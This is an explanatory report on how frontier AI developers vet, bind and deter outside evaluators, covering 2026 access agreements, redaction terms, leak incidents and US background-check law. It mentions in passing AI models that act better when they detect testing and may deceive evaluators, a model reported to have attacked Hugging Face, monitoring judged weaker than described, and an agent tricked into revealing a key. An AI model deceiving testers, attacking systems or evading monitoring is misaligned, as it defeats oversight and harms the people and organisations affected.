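# Vetting, nondisclosure terms and legal deterrence for outside AI researchers

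## Outside researchers, the secrets they can reach, and how secrets leak

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They keep much of what they know about their models secret, but they let some outside researchers study unreleased models and internal records. An outside researcher is anyone who does this work without being the developer's employee, such as an academic or a member of a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Most send questions to a model and study its answers, but a few now work in a developer's offices, on its laptops.

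Any of these arrangements could lead to a leak, in which secret material reaches someone not entitled to it through theft, deliberate disclosure or carelessness. Developers try to prevent leaks by their own staff with background checks, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts in which a person promises not to reveal or misuse specified information) and the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution. One argument for limiting outsiders' access is that all of these measures constrain them less. How much that matters depends on which secrets outsiders can reach and how secrets leak.

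### Why developers admit outsiders

When a developer says its model is safe, it usually relies on evidence it will not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the material to outside evaluators and have them publish their conclusions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, similarly argues for letting a third party examine sensitive internals and report only its conclusions.

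Developers can also learn from outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points to these assessors' independence and expertise, particularly in highly specialised or classified areas where a developer may lack the data or knowledge to run its own tests. A second team may catch a dangerous ability the first missed.

Outsiders had little of this access a few years ago. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. In 2024 a researcher at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models for an experiment on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.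 The researcher proposed that other outsiders do the same, working with the same models as employees, under confidentiality duties, while keeping their jobs elsewhere. That would let safety researchers use tools that developers do not offer the public, and would give the developer less influence over the results. Others doubted the second benefit, since a researcher who wants access again has a reason to go easy on the company that grants it.

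AI companies have since put the proposal into practice, at least partly. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an exercise that, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to what the company's own staff in a similar role have.

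Some models can tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. If such a model can also deceive, it might look harmless to anyone who only reads its answers, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need to look inside the model.

### What outsiders can reach

The most obvious secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Very few outside researchers have access to them.

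Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher can put questions to the model and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the researcher see all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model. They find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box interface and dependent on the developer's discretion. A developer can let researchers run some grey-box and white-box analyses through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

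The secret at stake is usually information, some of which comes from the model itself. A researcher who tests an unreleased model knows that it exists and roughly what it can do. Charnock and colleagues note that next-word probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its design. They also warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model, or examine the filters that block dangerous requests, learns how to defeat its protections.

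Outside researchers learn the rest from documents and people. An auditor may need training details, source code, logs and a company's organisational records, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. After an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, METR joined the investigation and read thousands of log entries on laptops the company supplied, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Conversation is probably the hardest of these channels to control, because a company can log which files a visitor opens but not what the visitor remembers from an interview. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

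An evaluator's ranking of its own secrets supports this. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity, none of which includes model weights. The lowest level is published material, followed by unpublished results and access keys for public models, then results from private models and the keys that open them. The highest level is sensitive business and technical information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

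For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, and a company can watch for such a file leaving its network, but a rival might need only a sentence or two to profit from a training method.

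Evaluators also have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions beforehand. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to refuse some monitoring that a developer would impose on its own staff.

### Four kinds of leaker

People leak for different reasons, and a measure that stops one person may do nothing about another.

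Careless leakers don't intend to leak anything. METR has published an unusually frank account of one such case. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a login page. The researcher had built the application largely with AI-written code, and a flaw in it disabled the login without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an access key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its ordinary work also involves very heavy usage and produces strange errors.

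No sensitive information got out because this researcher had no access to private models or confidential material. Only a month earlier, METR (2026) had said that it runs background and reference checks when hiring and trains each recruit individually, with mock questioning about sensitive topics. These precautions did not prevent the mistake, although METR's rule against putting its credentials on personal machines became explicit only afterwards.

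Most careless leaks are probably much smaller. METR's staff guidance warns about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays, rooms with poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets with inside knowledge. It also warns against telling people which models METR does *not* have, since a listener can work out by elimination which ones it does.

A second kind of person leaks from conscience, believing the public or a government ought to know something the developer is hiding. This person understands the duty of confidentiality and deliberately breaks it, perhaps accepting the punishment. Such leaks are a particular concern with outside evaluators, because developers bring them in to look for facts that might trouble someone's conscience. An evaluator who is free to publish an alarming conclusion presumably has less need to leak it, so publication terms affect security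 as well as openness.

The seller leaks for money or for a job with a competitor. There is demand for access to frontier models. In May 2026 METR learned that hackers, apparently after money, had targeted it and might be looking for such access. They tried stolen passwords, scanned METR's public services for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. These were attempts to break in, and METR reports no bribery, but a buyer who will pay for access might also make an offer to someone who already has it.

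Finally, a state may plant an agent or coerce a researcher. A planted agent aims to pass the checks and may wait years before taking anything. A coerced researcher may have been honest when hired and come under pressure afterward, through relatives abroad or a threat to a career at home. A single check before access begins is unlikely to catch someone who is coerced later.

### What a protective measure can do

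Legal and personnel measures work on the person in three ways. A background check screens people out before they see anything. An NDA creates a duty by defining what is confidential and having the researcher promise to protect it. The threat of sanctions, such as dismissal, damages and prison, is supposed to produce deterrence, which means preventing an act through the prospect of being caught and punished. A single measure often combines these functions. An NDA, for example, also gives the developer grounds to sue.

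Each function has an obvious gap when applied to the four leakers. A criminal record and a list of foreign contacts reveal little about whether someone will leave a key on an unprotected server. Sanctions may make people more careful in general, but nobody weighs the penalty for a leak they do not know they are causing. A clear duty, taught well, should help most with carelessness and does least against a spy. Threats seem best suited to the seller, who is already comparing what they could gain with what they could lose.

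Technical limits, by contrast, restrict what a person can take, whatever that person intends. Charnock and colleagues list several that other industries already use: temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions that cover only the task at hand, and on-site rooms for reading documents. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine such safeguards for evaluators who work remotely, in places the developer does not control. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a stricter design. Three outside groups planned their own studies of how people use the company's model, and Anthropic collected the data. The researchers analysed only aggregate results and never received users' conversations, so they could not have leaked them.

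Researchers who see less because of these limits may also find less. An evaluator without access to a model's internals may miss the deception that Apollo Research worries about. Permission settings also can't erase what an evaluator has legitimately learned, and technical systems can fail through carelessness. In May 2026, METR found that a database meant only for public models also contained some data from sensitive ones, and that a bug had left it open to outsiders. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and as far as METR can tell, nobody had exploited it before then.

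### Four cases for comparison

"Outside researcher" covers people in very different positions. Four cases, all of them simplified, make the differences easier to follow.

- (a) An employee of a frontier developer, who works on its risk assessments with company equipment. The developer hires this person, sets the terms of employment and can end them.
- (b) An evaluator from a nonprofit, who works on the developer's laptop and uses its internal tools. The nonprofit is the employer and does its own hiring checks, but the developer controls the device and can see what happens on it. The METR staff at Anthropic are close to this case.
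- (c) A foreign postdoctoral researcher at a US state university, who reaches an unreleased model remotely. The developer controls its own interface but not the researcher's computer or office. The university is both the employer and an arm of a state government.
- (d) An independent researcher who uses the same public interface as any customer, with no special contract. The developer has told this person nothing in confidence. The price is the quality of the research: public safeguards can mask what a model is able to do, and the tests come too late to affect the decision to release it.

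### The argument under test

The case for keeping outsiders at a distance has four premises:

1. A developer can screen outsiders less thoroughly than employees.
2. It can bind them less tightly.
3. It can punish them less severely, or less reliably, if they leak.
4. Screening, binding and punishing are what keep secrets safe.

These premises imply that each outsider a developer admits is a weaker point than an employee with the same access. The first three are comparisons, and their results may well differ between an evaluator working in the developer's office and a postdoc on a university network. The fourth is a claim about causes. The theft of METR's key is already evidence against it for carelessness, but a single theft of a public-model key is not evidence about spies.

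The phrase "with the same access" also matters, because an employee may spend years among a company's documents and colleagues, while an evaluator may get a few days with a black-box interface. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Even if a developer has less leverage over such an evaluator than over an employee, the evaluator has far less confidential information to reveal.

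## What the 2026 agreements with outside evaluators require

In 2026, as some evaluators began to get more than black-box access, developers wrote more detailed terms for them. Most of the public information about these terms comes from summaries by one of the parties, so a contract may contain clauses that its summary omits. According to the summaries, much of what developers ask for in return for access concerns what evaluators may publish.

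### METR's spring pilot

METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers), and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. According to METR, it then wrote a private report for each company. The company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. Each company received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

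METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes one such arrangement from the year before. Evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

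The pilot still left the companies with a good deal of control. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective.

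METR also explains how its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible, but together they suggest that a developer can influence a report without using any contractual right.

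The silent exit clause protected companies from unwelcome publicity, and METR presumably accepted it because companies might otherwise have refused to join. It did not help keep their information secret, because a company that withdrew in the third week would already have shown METR its model and internal data and would have had to rely on METR's duty of confidentiality.

The older approval rule still applied to other work. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat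 the evaluation as robust oversight. METR also defended the practice of review, because developers can share specific technical details more readily if they can check that none are published by accident.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

The METR team that Anthropic admitted in October has six members. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The six use Anthropic's hardware, offices and internal tools. Anthropic withholds a few predefined categories of information, such as customer data, communications protected by lawyer-client privilege and model architecture. It encourages its staff to discuss everything else with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

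Anthropic withholds architectural information from evaluators because they also work with other companies and could leak it by accident. It considers this information especially likely to leak and usually of little importance to a risk assessment. If it does matter, someone at Anthropic can explicitly approve sharing it. Withholding the information reduces the risk of leaks by outsiders, but Anthropic's own engineers presumably need it every day.

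Anthropic also limits access within METR to a small team under an enforceable contract, and it requires METR to wall that team off from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR already had a similar practice of siloing information internally at the most restricted level of its confidentiality policy.

The publication terms are looser than those in METR's earlier work with Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR keeps the right to state publicly what access and information it had.

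Few outsiders get these terms. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels:

- At the lowest level, evaluators receive only what a narrow investigation needs, and they need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require removals in defined categories, but the evaluators can say publicly whether they thought a removal was justified.
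- At the highest level, they have the same publication rights and employee-like access.

Only METR is at the highest level. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and give evaluators less information and narrower rights to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, worked under stricter publication terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. An evaluator can therefore see a great deal of confidential material and still have little freedom to publish, so access alone is a poor measure of how much a developer trusts an outsider.

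### How Anthropic has used its redaction rights

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in the weeks after the October announcement. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20. Anthropic had commissioned it before the announcement, under older terms that let the company veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor wording changes and improved a method in response to Anthropic's feedback, but changed no conclusions.

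METR's review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low but, as 春夏冬 reports, attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The confidential version of Anthropic's report contained examples of troubling behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public version implied. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. Anthropic had a veto but allowed all of this to be published, which counts in its favour, although one published review cannot show what the company would do with a more damaging one.

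The other two reviews appeared on November 5 and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the main assessment, but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR also added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

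METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. Despite redaction, it also published the unwelcome conclusion that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

The redactions stopped anyone else from checking the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about it, so another researcher might have read it differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. On this view, openly noting that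 evidence is missing only partly solves the problem.

It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic cut too much. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The November cuts are probably not a fair test of the October terms, since the right that METR describes covers any non-public information, while the October announcement limits removals to predefined categories.

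### OpenAI's terms for four evaluators

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. By September 2026, some evaluators were arguing that tests of nearly finished models came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in a model's development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

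OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. According to the announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can receive model versions saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. That covers much of what *Frontier AI Auditing* says an auditor may need, but OpenAI decides how much access to give for each evaluation.

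**Staff and equipment.** Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms. OpenAI must review and approve each embedded staff member beforehand, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Embedded staff work at OpenAI's offices on devices OpenAI provides. OpenAI pays for computing power, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment. The next section covers OpenAI's screening rules for its suppliers.

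Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

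Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Under OpenAI's plan, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

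**Conversations with employees.** OpenAI has approved a list of employees with whom Apollo's team may talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else contacts the team, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. If an employee tells the evaluators something, such as that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

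The case for attestation is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But the arrangement probably discourages employees who would speak to an evaluator only if their employer did not find out. Some of them may say nothing, and others may go to a journalist instead, so the rule could make a leak more likely.

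**Publication.** OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can say how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also request delays in publication. Its protocols use the term "responsible disclosure period", which in computer security normally means the time a company gets to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

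Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, a restriction it cannot negotiate case by case. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only findings about models that OpenAI has released. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers appear long before release, the ban covers some of the most important findings.

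**Disputes and conflicts of interest.** Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and the published process includes no outside arbitrator. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period is usually a wait before moving between two jobs that could conflict. Here it can reduce the risk that an evaluator is lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired, or takes the developer's secrets to a competitor.

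### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions

Evaluations are hard to compare when contract terms differ. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 as an attempt at a common baseline. It sets out the minimum access, independence and transparency a third-party evaluator should have for its assessment to be credible.

Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked. Readers could then compare its six weeks at OpenAI, heading by heading, with another evaluator's project elsewhere. Transluce's summary of the agreement does not suggest that OpenAI has promised to meet the standard, so for now AEF-1 mainly helps readers notice where an evaluation fell short, and it has little to do with preventing leaks.

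The table compares the main terms of the evaluations described so far.

| Evaluation | Access | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator can disclose about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot at four developers (February–March) | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | Each company approves its own non-public facts and can leave silently; none approves the public report | Redactions that METR judges highly relevant |
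| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI (June) | Model with and without safeguards, raw reasoning, written answers | OpenAI must approve the post | METR disclosed OpenAI's right to block conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic's risk report (October 20) | Internal version of the report | Anthropic can veto the review or redact any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions |
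| METR, research acceleration at Anthropic (November 5) | Extensive internal data | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR team at Anthropic (from October) | Employee-like, minus customer data, privileged material and architecture | No veto; removals in predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls in them | The access and information METR really had |
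| Apollo Research at OpenAI (four months) | Scoped access to training, tests and internal use | Redaction of confidential information; attestation for what employees say | Effects of redactions; refusals to attest |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Requests that OpenAI refused; effects of restrictions |

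### The critics and the evaluators' reply

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme compares it with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read internal Slack messages, where they might see what employees are telling one another. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

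OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The six-week pilot may not be OpenAI's final offer, but the programme so far is clearly narrower than "employee-like" suggests.

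Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too close to the industry, too small and too easy to remove, objections that broader access would not resolve. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts model access and tokens (credits for using a model) from developers. Gyges considers these a form of support because tokens are the developers' main product and METR's supply is worth millions of dollars.

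Gyges's most important point for the terms is that Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes what METR does, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which partly answer this complaint. They give Anthropic no veto, so METR can publish a critical report about what it has already seen. But the published terms do not appear to guarantee that METR will be invited back. Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it could keep that pledge by working with a different evaluator.

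Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would eventually like a pooled fund or the government to pay, though neither option is currently available. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

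The evaluators' main reply is that they can disclose the constraints they work under. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If an evaluator can publish a list of the requests a developer refused, the developer has a reason to refuse fewer, and readers can discount the findings accordingly. METR published such a list in November, and the public learned from it how much evidence was missing.

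This reply works only if evaluators are willing to use the right when it is awkward. In METR's account of the spring pilot, the evaluator considered its relationship with companies when deciding which redactions to contest. A fixed format such as AEF-1 could help, because an evaluator that must complete every heading has less room to leave out an uncomfortable one, but it would not protect the evaluator from losing access afterwards.

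### Which terms prevent leaks

An evaluator who has already decided to leak will not send the material to OpenAI for redaction, wait for an attestation or respect a publication delay, and a veto will not stop them either. These clauses govern the reports that honest evaluators submit. Their security value is limited to catching accidental disclosures, such as a detail in a chart that would let a competitor infer how a developer trained its model. That is a real benefit, but it hardly explains why a developer would need the power to block a whole report.

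Other clauses also restrict a dishonest evaluator. Anthropic withholds its architecture from the METR team, so nobody on the team can sell it. A company laptop lets the developer record and limit what its user copies. It also keeps files off personal machines like the one through which METR lost its access key. Isolating the team within METR means fewer people could make a mistake or come under pressure. OpenAI approves individual staff, which may keep out someone with an obvious conflict of interest, although the value of this check depends on how well it predicts behaviour.

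The rules on conversations belong partly in both groups. A list of approved employees limits what an evaluator hears, and therefore what the evaluator could pass on, but it also lets OpenAI influence which employees' worries reach the evaluator. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps those findings out of an authorised report. It does nothing to stop an unauthorised disclosure, because Transluce's staff will still know what they found.

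These terms weaken two premises of the argument for keeping outsiders at a distance, that a developer can't screen them as closely as it screens employees and that they are bound less tightly. OpenAI reviews Transluce's staff by name for security and conflicts of interest, and could in principle check them as closely as its own recruits. Von Arx complained that the assessors face limits on conversation that real employees don't. The evaluators can publish an assessment of the company, which employees normally can't, subject to redaction rights.

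The published terms reveal much less about punishment. Anthropic requires an enforceable contract, but neither 春夏冬's account of it nor Transluce's list of terms mentions damages or any other penalty for a leak. The clauses that best protect secrets also depend heavily on the evaluator being in the developer's offices. If a foreign postdoc used a model from a university computer, the developer could still limit access and ask to approve the researcher by name, but it could not control the device and the room as closely.

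## Background checks on employees and on outsiders

Published rules give little support to the premise that a developer can screen outsiders less thoroughly than its own employees, which is where the argument for keeping outsiders at a distance starts. On paper, OpenAI requires more screening of its contractors' staff than OpenAI or Anthropic has publicly described for employees. US law also restricts checks on employees more than checks on outsiders. It is less clear whether checking either group would catch many of the people who later leak.

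### What a private check covers

A background check examines a person's identity, record and ties before they get access. A company usually hires a screening firm to do most of it. The firm confirms the person's identity, searches court records for convictions, contacts former employers and universities, and compares the person's name with government sanctions lists. A search for conflicts of interest depends more on what the person discloses, such as shares in a competitor or a paid post at a foreign institute.

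Continuing monitoring covers what people do after their background checks. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which applies to US employees and contractors, allows the company to monitor anything they create, send, download or store on its systems, as far as the law permits. According to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic also recruited 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

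A private check is also much narrower than a government security clearance investigation, in which officials can consult police and intelligence records that companies can't see.

### What developers publish about their checks

OpenAI (2024) promises business customers in its security terms that it will run background checks, "where legally permissible", on employees who can see customer data or who support its services. The terms don't specify what the checks include. Anthropic's policy gives more detail. Depending on the role, Anthropic may contact referees, run a basic criminal record check, and search lists of sanctioned people and of "politically exposed persons", whose public positions make them a higher risk for bribery. It promises only "one or more" of these checks, so some employees may have had just one.

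OpenAI is far more specific about outside firms. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) apply to companies that provide consulting, support and similar services to OpenAI or on its behalf. Before such a company assigns anyone to the work, it must:

- verify the person's identity to the highest of three levels set by the US standards institute NIST, which involves a supervised check of documents and a biometric sample such as a fingerprint
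- search criminal records everywhere the person has lived or worked in the past seven years, or for the longest period the law allows
- confirm the person's education and past jobs, where the law permits
- compare the person's name with sanctions and export-control lists kept by the US Treasury, Commerce and State departments.

The company can't recruit for this work in comprehensively sanctioned territories, in areas of active armed conflict, or in countries where the State Department advises against all travel. It must send OpenAI a list of the people involved 15 days before work begins and report any change within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for evidence of the checks and require additional ones. Nobody on the list may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing, a rule that addresses a conflict of interest no search of court records would reveal.

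OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), an older and broader document, is vaguer about screening. It requires suppliers to verify identities and run background checks where lawful, but sets no standard for either. But it excludes the same kinds of location, and it lets OpenAI run its own ad-hoc checks on a supplier's staff, including extra checks on remote workers.

OpenAI's rules for suppliers show that a developer can require thorough checks on people it doesn't employ. The rules may be no stricter than OpenAI's checks on its own employees, because a company has to write down what it wants from a supplier but can vet its recruits without publishing the procedure. It is also unclear whether OpenAI applies the rules to evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and may not count as a supplier, although OpenAI approves each of its embedded staff. In a security paper for its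 OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI goes further than the supplier rules and promises that no individual or entity will get access to its models or intellectual property without its direct approval.

Relying on an outside firm creates a weakness, because the firm carries out most of the checks and the developer may see only the paperwork. The firm also has to make sure that only the people who passed can use the access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach the Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Checking the contractor's staff more carefully might not have prevented this, because the group was never supposed to have access.

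### Whom US law protects

Several US laws restrict what information an employer can ask for, buy or consider. Most regulate how a company runs a background check and do not prohibit checks altogether.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that screening firms compile about individuals. An employer that wants one must tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. If it intends to reject the person because of the report, it must first give them a copy so they can correct mistakes. These rules apply to reports used for employment purposes, which the act defines as evaluating someone "as an employee". Staff at the Federal Trade Commission have read this broadly enough to include some contractors and volunteers, but some courts have excluded independent contractors. Where the employment rules don't apply, a developer can still get a report on an outsider who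 gives written instructions for it.

California, where most frontier developers are based, also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which covers reports about a person's character, reputation or way of life. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer that commissions such a report from another firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Lyons said that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared" with a job candidate. This is a reasonable worry, since a planted agent could use the report to learn what investigators had noticed. But an honest applicant mistaken for a suspect with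 a similar name also needs a way to find out and object.

Under California's Fair Chance Act, most employers can't ask about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional offer. To withdraw the offer because of a conviction, the employer must consider whether that conviction matters for that job and give the applicant a chance to respond. In its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist*, OpenAI says it will follow this act and similar ordinances in San Francisco and Los Angeles County. For workers in unincorporated parts of that county, it also lists duties for which it believes a criminal record could be relevant, including keeping confidential information secret.

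**National origin and citizenship.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that this prohibition does not by itself cover citizenship, but a separate provision of immigration law bars citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing. The provision protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary visas, such as most foreign postdocs. Title VII has an exception for certain national-security requirements, and the immigration provision has one for distinctions required by another law, a regulation or a government contract.

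The table shows how far each law reaches beyond a developer's own employees and applicants.

| Law | What it limits | Protection for an outsider against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Use of purchased background reports | Disputed for contractors; a permitted purpose is always necessary |
| California investigative-report law | Reports on character and way of life | Uncertain; the hiring rules refer to employees |
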